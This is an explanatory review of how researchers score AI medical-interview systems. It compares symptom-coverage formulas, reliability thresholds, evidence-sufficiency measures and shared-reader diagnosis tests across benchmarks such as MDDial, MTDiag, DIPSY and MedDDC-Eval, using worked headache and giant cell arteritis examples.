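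A system that asks seven relevant questions scores lower than one that asks two relevant questions and an irrelevant one. For a dialogue no longer than the original, *N*pred cancels out of the formula and the score is *k*/*N*gold, so irrelevant questions don't lower it until the dialogue exceeds the original's length. For a longer dialogue, the score is *k* × *N*gold/*N*pred², which falls quickly even if every extra question is relevant. The original's length is hardly a clinical ideal. Macherla and colleagues built each dialogue from a stored case, so its length depends on how many symptoms the case happened to list.

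The score also depends on the list of relevant symptoms. Macherla and colleagues define this list only as the symptoms "corresponding to" the disease. In another of their dialogues, which ends in a diagnosis of rhinitis (an inflamed lining of the nose), the doctor asks about an ulcer and the patient denies having one. That question would count as relevant if the list included everything that came up in rhinitis consultations, but probably not if the list came from a medical textbook.

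Even a perfect list of questions for one disease omits questions that a doctor should ask to check for other diseases. A careful doctor would ask a patient with a three-week headache about any blow to the head, because it can cause slow bleeding inside the skull. If the reference diagnosis is giant cell arteritis, the disease-wise score counts this question as irrelevant.

### Weighting the symptoms

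The disease-wise score gives the same credit for a symptom that nearly every patient has as for one that hardly anyone has. Chouayfati and colleagues propose weighting each symptom by its frequency in the disease. They take the frequencies from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a reference catalogue of the signs and symptoms of diseases, and replace the credit of 1 with

*w*(*s*, *d*) = 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1

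for a symptom *s* of disease *d*, running from symptoms that every patient has to very rare ones. A symptom that is not on the disease's list still earns 0.

To apply this to a free conversation, a program has to recognise which symptom each question is about. Chouayfati and colleagues match phrases in the questions to codes in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical thesaurus, so that "does your jaw hurt when you chew?" and "any jaw claudication?" should receive the same code. If the program fails to recognise a phrase, a good question gets no credit. A tester can also use the codes to compare the questions with the lists for other diseases. In dialogue B, where the system asked about stress and screen time, this would show that its questions fit migraine and that none fit giant cell arteritis.

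However, a symptom's frequency is a poor guide to how much it helps the diagnosis. In the studies that van der Geest and colleagues pooled, jaw pain on chewing, a tender scalp and visual disturbance each affected between a third and two-fifths of people with giant cell arteritis. The ontology classes a symptom as "frequent" if 30% to 79% of patients have it, so all three would get a weight of 0.5. But the likelihood ratio for jaw pain was about four times that for visual disturbance, so asking about jaw pain was far more informative, though a system would get the same credit for either question.

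The weights also make high scores harder to reach for some diseases than for others. If the rest of the disease-wise formula stays the same, dialogue A scores 1.5/4, or 0.375, against an original of equal length, compared with 0.75 without the weights. The same questions score lower with the weights because giant cell arteritis has few symptoms that most patients share, apart from headache, which this patient had already reported.

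*"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"* (2022) points out that a symptom such as fever can be common in many diseases and so fail to distinguish them. To choose questions, its system combines frequency with mutual information, a statistic that is zero when a symptom is equally common in people with and without the disease. *A Weighted Heterogeneous Graph Based Dialogue System* (2020) also describes a system that chooses questions, and multiplies a symptom's frequency in a disease by a factor that shrinks as more diseases share the symptom. Either weight could be used in a coverage score, and would give less credit for asking about fever than frequency alone does.

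### Questions a doctor must ask

Clinicians can also decide directly which questions matter. For Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, a language model drafted the "must-ask" items for each of 5,200 invented patients, drawing on clinical guidelines. Three experts then voted on every item, and only those with at least two votes survived. Each item *r* has an importance *I*(*r*), and *m*(*r*) is 1 if the system covered it and 0 otherwise:

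score = Σ *I*(*r*) × *m*(*r*) / Σ *I*(*r*)

This is weighted recall. Besides symptoms, the items cover warning signs of an emergency, medical history, medication, travel and the effect of the illness on daily life. One category covers questions that check for other diseases, either because the patient could easily have them or because they would be dangerous to miss, so the question about a blow to the head could earn credit here.

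Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached about 52% after nine or ten turns, while DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40% and a Qwen3 model at 30% to 35%. They interpret this as a failure to ask about nearly half of what the experts considered critical, but that may be too harsh. The dataset has roughly a dozen items per patient and the interview stops after 12 turns, so a system that asks about one item at a time has almost no turns left for anything else. They also call the plotted measure "precision" in one place but treat it as coverage in another. Language models judged whether each question covered an item, and they agreed with the experts only about three-quarters of the time.

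Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, had clinicians compile a list of features for each of 26 diseases. For breast cancer, a lump that the doctor can feel has high weight and an itchy nipple has medium weight. The system asks multiple-choice questions, and a language model splits the answers into separate pieces of information. Each piece that matches the guideline earns 2 points if the feature has high weight and 1 if it has medium weight, but repeated information earns nothing extra.

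An option the patient does not choose counts as a denial, and a denial adds as much to the score as a confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with a tight chest chooses shortness of breath from a list that also offers a racing heart, cold sweats, dizziness, and vomiting or nausea, so one question yields five pieces of information. Counting denials is sensible because absent symptoms help a diagnosis, but a system could raise its score just by offering longer lists. The total also has no upper limit common to all diseases, so it is hard to say what a good score is.

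Unlike most other studies, this one used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to make the diagnosis whichever system or clinician had asked the questions. Differences in accuracy should therefore come from the histories. In interviews of five turns, human clinicians averaged 7.29 points, and GPT-4o-mini then diagnosed 68.2% of their patients correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged more points, 7.84, but only 65.4% of its patients were diagnosed correctly. GPT-4.1 did better than the clinicians on both measures, with 8.12 points and 74.6%.

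Longer interviews, of up to nine turns, collected more information without making the diagnoses more accurate. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. After five turns, the history included pain in the side, less urine than usual and no previous urinary stones, and the diagnosis was correct. A sixth question revealed that the pain was severe, 7 out of 10, and the diagnosis changed to renal colic, the pain caused by a urinary stone. Because the question was reasonable and the answer was true, a coverage score would not penalize the question, even though the diagnosing model misinterpreted the answer.

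Seo and colleagues ran three Qwen 2.5 models in Korean and in English, and the Korean interviews scored higher for coverage but led to less accurate diagnoses. In Korean the models asked about a wider range of symptoms, while in English they often followed up a single symptom in depth. Scoring against a list of features rewards breadth, even when one more question about the same symptom would settle the diagnosis.

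### Symptoms the patient confirms

Some measures give credit only when the patient actually has the symptom. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, use "evidence" to cover both symptoms and risk factors. For a patient with the set of evidence *E*, and a system that asks about the set *Ê*,

positive evidence recall = |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*E*|

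They average this over all patients. They don't report precision, because a question that gets a "no" may be what a doctor needs to rule out a dangerous disease. They leave it to later work to measure how useful such answers are.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues tested several systems on about 140,000 synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases. These are the results for three systems that aimed to name the single correct disease:

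| System | Average questions | Positive evidence recall | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED | 5.47 | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| AARLC | 6.73 | 32.8% | 99.2% |
| CASANDE | 19.53 | 98.1% | 98.8% |

BED missed more than four-fifths of the evidence but diagnosed almost every patient correctly. It picks the question with the largest expected effect on the disease probabilities, and stops when no remaining question has a large expected effect. A few such questions may be enough when there are only 49 diseases and the patients are synthetic. A low recall score therefore doesn't show whether the questioning was careless or efficient.

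High recall does not guarantee sensible questioning either. A doctor reviewed 20 interviews by a version of CASANDE, the authors' own system, trained to list plausible diseases. That version also found 98% of the evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the doctor gave it 4.35 for asking enough questions but 3.25 for asking them in a logical order. None of the coverage formulas accounts for order. The doctor also said that, with more diseases to consider, he would have looked for more negative evidence early.

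Fansi Tchango and colleagues capture some of the value of denials by looking at the diagnosis. Their rule-out rate measures how often the system leaves a severe disease off a patient's list of plausible diagnoses when it does not belong there. But a system can leave a disease off without having considered it. At the start of the interviews, the best system on this measure was more than 20 percentage points ahead of CASANDE, which kept a larger number of severe diseases on its list until it had evidence against them.

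Two further measures follow the system's probabilities from turn to turn. If *b*(*t*) is the set of probabilities after turn *t*, and *y* is the reference set,

exploration score = 1 − exp(−KL(*b*(*t*−1) ‖ *b*(*t*)))

confirmation score = exp(−KL(*y* ‖ *b*(*t*)))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The exploration score is 0 if an answer does not change the system's probabilities, and the confirmation score is 1 if those probabilities equal the reference. Both scores depend on how the system uses an answer, which symptom coverage does not measure. They can be calculated only if the system outputs its probabilities at every turn.

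Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, take a less favourable view of denials. They count positive findings, negative findings and the positive hit rate:

positive hit rate = positive findings / (positive findings + negative findings)

Findings include the patient's answers and the results of examinations and tests. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 6.98 positive and 2.84 negative findings per patient, so 71% of its findings were positive, the highest hit rate of 15 models. The paper labels its figures "positive findings per turn", but they are totals per patient. Dividing by the average of 6.52 turns gives about 1.07 positive findings per turn for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model in the test.

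Tang and colleagues treat fewer negative findings as better, so a system loses marks for asking the patient with a headache whether they have hit their head, if the answer is no. It gains marks for asking about symptoms it can already be fairly sure of, because the answer is most likely to be yes. The positive and negative labels are also somewhat unreliable, because the simulated patient labels its own answers. It is instructed to improvise when its information does not fit the question, so a positive finding may be a symptom it made up.

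### Two hard cases

Take the variant of dialogue A in which the patient denies all three symptoms and the system diagnoses giant cell arteritis anyway. Now suppose that another patient, aged 74, opens with everything at once: a new headache, a scalp too sore to comb, a jaw that aches at meals and a brief loss of sight in one eye. The system asks nothing, diagnoses giant cell arteritis and sends the patient for urgent tests. These are the scores for the two conversations, assuming an original dialogue with four doctor's turns:

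| Measure | Three relevant questions, all denied | Full self-report, no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rate | 100% if the record contains the denials, 0% if not | Undefined |
| Disease-wise score | 0.75, the maximum | 0 |
| Must-ask items on scalp, jaw and vision | Full credit | No credit |
| Positive evidence recall | 0% | 0% |
| Positive findings | 0 | 0 |

The system gets the same disease-wise score for the patient who says no three times as for the patient in dialogue A, who says yes three times. By the earlier calculation for patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease, three yeses raise the chance of disease to roughly 83%. On the same assumptions, three noes would lower it to about 17%. The measures that require a yes do distinguish between these two patients, but they would also give no credit to a system that sensibly moved on to another diagnosis after three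 noes.

Macherla and colleagues' dataset includes dialogues in which the patient volunteers everything and the doctor gives a diagnosis straight after the self-report. A system that reproduced one of these dialogues word for word would have a disease-wise score of 0. Asking one relevant question first would raise the score to 0.25, the highest possible score for such a case. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by telling their simulated patient to open with only one or two symptoms, but real patients may open with more.

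A tester could deal with the talkative patient by counting volunteered symptoms as covered. But the system would still get credit for questioning the patient who answered no three times, because it asked about the right symptoms. Symptom coverage doesn't take into account what the patient reported, which is the evidence for a diagnosis.

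## Scoring the diagnosis and the questions together

If a tester reports diagnostic accuracy and symptom coverage as two separate averages, readers can't tell whether the correct diagnoses came from the dialogues with good questions. The reliability score that Macherla and colleagues introduced with MDDial checks both in the same dialogue. But the score depends heavily on the dialogue's length and the tester's threshold, so a sensible dialogue can fail.

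### What two averages leave open

Let *A* be the share of dialogues with a correct diagnosis, and *S* the share in which the system asked enough relevant questions, by whatever standard the tester prefers. The share in which both are true, *J*, has these limits:

max(0, *A* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*A*, *S*)

Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and questions 60 of them well. At most 60 patients can have had both. At least 40 must have had both, because 80 and 60 add up to 140 and there are only 100 patients. Systems at different points in this range behave very differently:

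| *J* | Accuracy after good questioning | Accuracy after poor questioning | Correct diagnoses that followed poor questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| 48% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

With *J* at 40%, the system makes all its mistakes after questioning the patient well. This could happen if it asks little when the self-report makes the disease obvious, and asks carefully but still gets the diagnosis wrong when the case is hard. At 48%, the quality of the questions makes no difference to accuracy. At 60%, good questioning always ends in a correct diagnosis. That would not prove that the questions produced the diagnosis, because some diseases may be easy both to ask about and to recognise.

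Some earlier studies added the two scores together, sometimes with weights. Macherla and colleagues object that this ignores the connection between the symptoms and the diagnosis. The simple average of 0.8 and 0.6 is indeed 0.7 in every row of the table.

### The MDDial experiment

For a single dialogue, the reliability score is

*R* = 1 if the diagnosis is correct and the disease-wise score is at least *t*

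*R* = 0 otherwise

where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A system's reliability is the average of *R* over all its dialogues. This is *J*, with "enough relevant questions" defined as a disease-wise score of at least *t*. If *t* is 0, every dialogue passes and reliability equals accuracy.

Macherla and colleagues built the MDDial dialogues from an existing set of structured records covering 12 diseases and 118 symptoms. Annotators wrote four English sentence templates for each of five purposes: the patient's opening, the doctor's question, a yes, a no, and the diagnosis. A program then filled in the symptoms and diseases. This produced 1,725 dialogues for training, 154 for validation and 237 for testing.

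In the test, the model asked a simulated patient questions and then named a disease. The patient answered each question yes or no, and answered no about anything missing from the stored case.

The two models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, were small even for 2023. Macherla and colleagues chose them because they thought sensitive clinical data should be handled by a model that runs locally. They trained both on single exchanges between patients and doctors, and then on MDDial. To see whether the models had only learned the templates, they also tested them on machine paraphrases, which they checked by hand, and on new templates written by other people.

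| Wording | Model | Accuracy | Average disease-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-2 | 28.7% | 0.262 |
| Original | DialoGPT | 47.5% | 0.309 |
| Machine paraphrase | GPT-2 | 30.2% | 0.263 |
| Machine paraphrase | DialoGPT | 48.1% | 0.316 |
| New templates by people | GPT-2 | 32.3% | 0.221 |
| New templates by people | DialoGPT | 48.8% | 0.241 |

The 12 diseases are about equally common, so a program that always named the same one would be right in roughly 8% of cases. Both models did much better than that, but at a threshold of 0.5, each had a reliability below 0.2 on the original wording. DialoGPT was much more accurate, but its lead shrank as the threshold rose, and at high thresholds the two models were about equally reliable.

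Coverage fell for both DialoGPT and GPT-2 on the new templates written by people, and Macherla and colleagues report lower reliability there. Accuracy rose by only about three dialogues for DialoGPT and eight or nine for GPT-2, so the gain may be due to chance.

Macherla and colleagues also argue that the disease-wise score is better than the matching rate, which compares the questions with the individual patient's record. Their reason is that the disease-wise score ranks the two models in the same order as accuracy does. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of producing the same order by luck. The argument is also odd in principle, because a coverage measure is meant to catch what accuracy misses, and one that always gave the same ranking as accuracy would be redundant.

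### Why correct diagnoses failed the threshold

Macherla and colleagues infer from the low reliability scores that the models do not necessarily draw on relevant symptoms, even when they diagnose correctly. The figures do show that many correct diagnoses failed to meet the reliability threshold of 0.5. DialoGPT was right in 47.5% of dialogues, but fewer than 20% of its dialogues had both a correct diagnosis and a reliability score above 0.5, so at least 58% of its correct diagnoses fell short. For GPT-2, at least 30% of correct diagnoses did.

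Irrelevant questions are only one way to fall short. Take an original dialogue of six doctor's turns, about the average for the test set, and assume as before that the formula counts doctor's turns. To reach 0.5, a system has to do the following:

| Length of the system's dialogue | Questions asked | Relevant questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 2 | Cannot pass |
| 4 turns | 3 | 3 |
| 6 turns | 5 | 3 |
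| 8 turns | 7 | 6 |
| 10 turns | 9 | 9 |
| 11 turns | 10 | Cannot pass |

A system that names the right disease fails if it asks only two questions or as many as ten, even if all of them are excellent. The rule is also harder for GPT-2 to meet, because its dialogues averaged 7.64 turns, compared with 6.13 for DialoGPT. GPT-2 needed six relevant questions out of seven in an eight-turn dialogue, while DialoGPT needed three out of five in a six-turn dialogue. Some of GPT-2's low reliability may therefore be due to its longer dialogues.

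Length explains DialoGPT's score less well, because its dialogues were on average about as long as the originals. In a six-turn dialogue of the right length, a score of 0.309 corresponds to about two relevant questions out of five. It seems likely that DialoGPT often asked about the wrong things, although an average can hide many dialogues that were too short or too long, and this one also includes the wrong diagnoses.

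The similar results at high thresholds also show little about the two models. Even a perfect six-turn dialogue scores only 5/6, or 0.83. A system can reach a threshold of 0.9 only if the original dialogue has at least ten turns, and the longest in the test set has 13. Almost every dialogue fails at that threshold whatever the model asks, so the two models' scores have to be close. Macherla and colleagues' measure could hardly have shown a difference there, though they take the similarity as a sign that DialoGPT isn't necessarily more reliable than GPT-2.

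They give no clinical reason for preferring any threshold, and they sensibly calculated the score at steps of 0.1 instead of choosing one. But the threshold can still change whether an individual case passes. If the original dialogue has six turns, a system that asks two relevant questions scores 0.33, which passes at a threshold of 0.3 and fails at 0.4.

The results by disease raise a different doubt. DialoGPT diagnosed dermatitis, an inflammation of the skin, correctly every time, and never recognised coronary heart disease, an outer ear infection or a traumatic brain injury. Yet rash and itching were among the symptoms it neglected most. Rash came up in its dialogues 27% as often as in the test set, and itching 48% as often. Perhaps the patients with dermatitis had already mentioned their skin in the self-report, so DialoGPT may have had good evidence without asking. It may also have guessed,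 and a low disease-wise score is consistent with either explanation.

The score can also err in the other direction. If the headache patient who denies all three symptoms does have giant cell arteritis, a system that diagnosed it anyway earns full credit at a threshold of 0.5, even though every answer counted against the diagnosis. To show that a system did not "draw on" the symptoms, one would need to test whether the answers changed its diagnosis, and the reliability score does not measure this.

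Macherla and colleagues report the average disease-wise score but not *S*, the share of dialogues that reached each threshold. Without *S*, readers cannot tell whether DialoGPT was more accurate after good questions than after bad ones, the connection the score was meant to capture. Testers could solve this by reporting the share of dialogues with each of the four combinations of right or wrong diagnosis and good or poor questioning. *R* is 0 for three of these combinations, so a system that asks good questions but misreads the answers gets the same score as one that fails at both.

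Larger models have since done better at diagnosing from MDDial, but on an easier task. Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, gave models the test dialogues to read and had them name the disease. Asked directly, Gemini was right in 71% of cases, Claude in 57% and DeepSeek in 21%. With a structured prompt to extract the symptoms, compare candidate diseases and check the criteria for each, these figures rose to 75%, 69% and 48%. The dialogues already contained the questions, so these results don't measure how well the models would question a patient.

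### What MTDiag adds

Chouayfati and colleagues published MTDiag in August 2026, partly because they considered template dialogues like MDDial's too rigid. It combines 1.3 million synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, 68,346 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, and 415 patients from published case reports. Every case has the same format, with standard codes for symptoms and diagnoses. The system under test sees only the opening complaint.

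They selected hospital patients to resemble people who might consult a chatbot. They left out anyone who arrived by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10 or needed immediate resuscitation. Among admitted patients, they kept only those with a discharge diagnosis that matched one from the emergency department. They accept that the rule may skew the data in the system's favour. This rule probably also removes some patients whose first diagnosis looked right but later proved wrong, who would be especially useful for studying premature closure.

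Their version of the reliability score still requires a correct diagnosis and enough coverage, but it weights each symptom by its frequency in the disease. This makes a single threshold even harder to justify. Dialogue A has a weighted score of 0.375, so it fails a threshold of 0.5 and gets the same reliability as the lucky guess in dialogue C. If every listed symptom of a disease has a weight of 0.5, no set of questions can reach that threshold.

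The length penalty also needs a reference, but the hospital records and case reports have no ideal dialogue. For these, Chouayfati and colleagues suggest using the number of symptoms listed for the disease. If that list had 20 symptoms, dialogue A would score 0.15 without the weights and 0.075 with them. A fair threshold would have to vary by disease.

Chouayfati and colleagues also use measures that do not depend on the total number of relevant questions. One checks whether the system established the *sine qua non* symptoms, without which a patient cannot have the disease. If the system did not establish one of them, the diagnosis counts as invalid even when it matches the reference. The researchers call a correct diagnosis reached this way a "diagnostic hallucination".

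The veto has an advantage because a missing necessary symptom is a more definite fault than a low average, but many diseases have no necessary symptom that a patient could report. None of the three symptoms in dialogue A could serve as a veto, since each is absent in most patients with giant cell arteritis. The veto would therefore not apply to dialogue C unless the list contained some other symptom that was necessary.

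The veto suits psychiatric disorders better, because diagnostic manuals define many of them by required symptoms. Yuan and colleagues, for example, turned the criteria of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, into rules that check for core symptoms, a minimum number of symptoms and any condition that rules out the diagnosis.

Elsewhere, a veto based on the questions that clinicians consider essential would reject correct diagnoses for lack of facts they do not require. Annotators for *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of medical consultation systems, agreed fairly well on which items were essential, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 across 1,847 items (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They disagreed about some risk factors, such as whether a smoking history is essential for pneumonia or only supporting, and labeled such items "essential" if a guideline explicitly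 listed them. That is a reasonable rule for what a doctor should ask, but people who have never smoked get pneumonia, so the diagnosis does not require a history of smoking.

A *pathognomonic* symptom is enough to establish a disease by itself. The textbook example is Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks of people with measles. Chouayfati and colleagues count it as an error if a system fails to ask about or recognise such a symptom of the disease it diagnoses. Failing to recognise one is clearly a mistake, but failing to ask is less clearly so, because many patients with the disease may not have the symptom and other evidence may be sufficient.

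### Stopping too soon and pursuing one idea

Chouayfati and colleagues flag premature closure when the system names a disease before it has brought out a sufficient share of the patient's symptoms, weighted by frequency. They say no established clinical threshold exists, and leave the tester to choose one. Suppose the four symptoms in the headache case had equal weight and the self-report counted towards the total. The system would then have brought out 25% of the symptoms in dialogue C and 100% in dialogue A. Both dialogues would pass a cutoff of 20%, but only A would pass a cutoff of 50%.

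A high cutoff could penalise efficient questioning. For example, a 50% cutoff would probably flag many dialogues by the BED system, even though it correctly diagnosed almost all of Fansi Tchango and colleagues' synthetic patients by asking a few well-chosen questions.

Another flag marks anchoring, which means holding on to an early idea and asking only questions that fit it, as the system does in dialogue B. Coverage might not reveal anchoring if the tester compares the questions with the disease the system named, as Chouayfati and colleagues do in a conference poster on MTDiag, because B's questions suit a tension-type headache well.

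However, their paper defines anchoring in two ways. The first requires all the questions to point to a single *incorrect* disease. Whether the system anchored then depends partly on whether its diagnosis was right, so a lucky guess can never count as anchoring. The second covers any dialogue that explores only one candidate, even the correct one. Dialogue A may count as anchoring under this definition. Its questions about the scalp, jaw and vision all concern symptoms of giant cell arteritis, which is why its coverage is so high. The only reason it might not count is that visual changes also occur in migraine.

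Coverage and the anchoring flag can thus conflict. If the system in dialogue A also asks about a blow to the head, it sensibly explores an alternative. But if the original dialogue has four turns, the extra question lowers the system's unweighted disease-wise score from 0.75 to 0.48, which changes its reliability score from 1 to 0 at a threshold of 0.5.

Chouayfati and colleagues also sort errors into three tiers by the kind of harm they could do:

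| Tier | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct harm | Recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient's actual disease |
| 2 | Delay of care | Diagnosing a minor condition when the patient has an urgent one |
| 3 | Instructional failure | Leaving out critical advice |

Dialogue B is a tier 2 error. Dialogue C's questions are equally poor, but its diagnosis is correct, so it fits none of the tiers unless the system also gives bad advice. The tiers also have no obvious place for a false alarm. If the same system diagnosed giant cell arteritis in someone with a tension headache, that person might have an unnecessary biopsy without receiving any treatment unsafe for them.

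### Results for current models

The MTDiag paper contains no model scores, which Chouayfati and colleagues leave to future work, and their poster has no model results either. Their measures are therefore proposals, and it is not yet clear how often a current system would trigger the veto or the flags.

The closest results come from psychiatry. In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five models interview 345 simulated patients with 23 psychiatric disorders. Each patient opens with one symptom and reveals others only when a question targets them, and interviews last at most 20 turns. Besides accuracy, *DIPSY* measures evidence sufficiency, the share of the evidence required for the diagnosis that the model collected. This evidence includes how long the symptoms have lasted and how they affect daily life. Symptoms that the patient denies also count, so evidence sufficiency is partly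 a measure of coverage.

They report accuracy and collected evidence as separate averages, which brings back the problem of the two averages. Let *D* be the average share of required evidence over all interviews. If every interview with a wrong diagnosis had collected all the evidence for that diagnosis, the average for the correct ones would be as low as possible, at (*A* + *D* − 1)/*A*. If the wrong ones had collected none, it would be as high as possible, at *D*/*A* or 100%, whichever is lower. These are the results with GPT 5.6 Terra as both the simulated patient and the judge, with the possible range in the last column:

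| Model | Accuracy | Evidence collected, all interviews | Average turns | Evidence collected, correct diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 69% | 8.41 | 59% to 91% |
| GPT 5.4 | 74% | 73% | 15.06 | 63% to 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 67% | 7.30 | 54% to 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 58% | 11.50 | 9% to 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 63% | 19.37 | 11% to 100% |

Even for the three most accurate models, the correct diagnoses might have been based on little more than half of the required evidence or on nearly all of it. Both extremes are unlikely, but the averages don't rule them out. Llama 3.3 collected almost as much evidence as Gemini 3.8 Flash but was right far less often, so collecting evidence did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Part of the reason may be that Shin and colleagues score the evidence against the disorder the model names, even when it is the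 wrong one.

Small differences between models also depend on the test. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT 5.6 Terra as patient and judge, GPT 5.4's interviews became about four and a half turns shorter, and Claude Sonnet 5 overtook GPT 5.4 on evidence collected, by 72% to 70%. *EviDial* (2026) comes closer to a joint score by measuring whether the dialogue contains evidence for the predictions that match the reference, but it covers only depression.

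## Whether the patient's answers support the diagnosis

A history supports a diagnosis if it contains enough evidence to justify that diagnosis, whatever the system did with the evidence. Suppose two systems ask the same questions, get the same answers and both diagnose giant cell arteritis. The diagnosis has equal support in both cases, even if one system used the answers and the other ignored them. Unlike symptom coverage, support depends on what the patient said, so it is weaker if the patient reports no scalp, jaw or vision symptoms.

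No accepted formula determines how much evidence is enough. Likelihood ratios, like those for dialogue A, would be a natural basis for one, but doctors do not have good ratios for every symptom. Researchers have instead given the history to a separate model to diagnose, asked a judge whether it is sufficient, or compared it with a list of the evidence required to diagnose the disease. Some of these tests assess support for the reference diagnosis and others for the system's diagnosis, but the two diagnoses are the same when the system is right.

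### One reader for every history

When a system both questions the patient and names the disease, its accuracy depends on both skills. In *MedDDC-Eval*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2026) separate them by having the same model, DeepSeek-V3, make a diagnosis from every finished history, with the same instructions. If it makes better diagnoses from one system's histories than from another's, the difference should come from the histories. Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make every diagnosis for the same reason.

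The test has 170 cases in Chinese, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. Fifteen medical annotators compiled 287 reference diagnoses and 1,451 questions that a doctor should ask. Eight systems each interviewed a simulated patient five times per case. Zhang and colleagues then calculated one F1 score for the reader's diagnoses, pooling the matches and errors from all cases, and another for how well the system's questions covered the annotators' list. They dropped a question from the list if the patient volunteered the answer, so that the system wasn't penalised for not asking it.

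To measure how much the choice of diagnostician matters, the study had each system's own model diagnose from the same histories and with the same prompt as the shared reader. Replacing the system's own model with the reader raised diagnosis F1 for all eight systems, by 2.2 to 19.0 points. It also reversed the order of the two systems in 5 of the 28 possible pairs on the hospital cases and in 10 on the consultation cases.

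These are the F1 scores on the consultation cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 as the reader but reported only total scores, in which diagnosis F1 has a weight of one half. Since nothing else in the total depends on the reader, the last column follows from the change in the total:

| System that asked the questions | Own model diagnoses | DeepSeek-V3 diagnoses | GPT-5.4 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
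| Qwen3-32B, after extra training | 36.5 | 41.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.6 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 20.8 | 39.5 | 32.3 |
| Doctor-R1 | 27.8 | 37.4 | 31.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 32.4 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 34.3 | 30.5 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 14.5 | 33.5 | 26.7 |

Baichuan-M2 scored 14.5 with its own diagnoses, less than half of GPT-5.4's score. Yet DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed almost as well from Baichuan-M2's histories as from GPT-5.4's. A developer who saw only the scores for the models' own diagnoses might try to improve Baichuan-M2's questions, although the larger fault was in how it interpreted the answers.

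However, the ranking depends on which model reads the histories. The histories that Qwen3-32B collected rank second when DeepSeek-V3 reads them and seventh when GPT-5.4 does. Those from the extra-trained version fall from first to third. Zhang and colleagues correctly report that this version has the highest total with every reader they tried, but the total also includes question coverage and speed. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, six of the eight systems score within two points of one another, and a system's score can easily vary that much between runs.

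DeepSeek-V3 also proposed which diagnoses matched the references, and it may have been more likely to accept diagnoses worded as it would word them. That could be one reason it outscored GPT-5.4, a newer model, on GPT-5.4's own histories.

A more basic problem is that the reader can guess the diagnosis. If it names giant cell arteritis whenever it sees a persistent headache, it will do so for dialogue C whether or not the patient's answers support that diagnosis. Testing the reader on the opening statement alone, for comparison, would control for this. Johri and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-4, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. A reader can also misinterpret a good history, as GPT-4o-mini did for the patient with acute kidney injury in Seo and colleagues' study.

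### Good coverage without support, and the reverse

Asking the recommended questions does not reliably lead to a well-supported diagnosis, so measuring coverage alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues averaged the five runs for each combination of case and system and found that the correlation between coverage and diagnosis scores was 0.147 across 800 combinations on the hospital cases and 0.101 across 560 on the consultation cases. Differences in coverage account for only 1% to 2% of the variation in diagnosis scores.

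On the hospital cases, 71 combinations were in the top third for coverage and the bottom third for diagnosis, and 76 were in the bottom third for coverage and the top third for diagnosis. If the two scores were unrelated, one would expect about 89 in each group.

Some of this weakness may be noise. The cases have fewer than two reference diagnoses on average, so a single match can change the diagnosis score a lot. Differences in difficulty between cases could also hide a stronger link within each case. When scores were averaged over all cases, systems with better coverage tended to have better diagnosis scores, with correlations of 0.566 and 0.303, but eight systems are too few to conclude much.

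Zhang and colleagues describe one patient with what looked like acute jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes. After Qwen3-32B received extra training, the reader of its histories identified the right family of diseases more often, and the diagnosis score rose by 43.3 points. Coverage fell by 1.2 points and remained low, at 38.6, because the system still had not asked about certain exposures, accompanying symptoms and parts of the medical history. Seven of the 170 cases followed this pattern.

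In such a case, a few well-chosen answers may be enough, because jaundice points strongly to the liver, the bile ducts or the blood. They apparently were enough for the BED system's synthetic patients. But the reader may instead have filled the gaps with a likely guess. The scores are the same either way, so one would have to look at what the patient said to tell which happened.

In a case of acute abdominal pain, by contrast, the extra training raised coverage by 22.5 points but lowered the diagnosis score by 0.7. The system asked more consistently about the course of the pain, earlier tests and signs of instability. These were sensible questions, but the answers did not help the reader name the disease.

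The extra training was reinforcement learning on 912 separate hospital cases. After each practice interview, Qwen3-32B received rewards for the diagnosis that another model drew from the history, for coverage, and for other things such as correct formatting and stopping within a set number of turns. Diagnosis F1 rose from 33.1 to 44.6 on the hospital test cases. It rose from 39.8 to 41.8 on the consultation cases, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain is −1.9 to 5.8, so there may have been no improvement.

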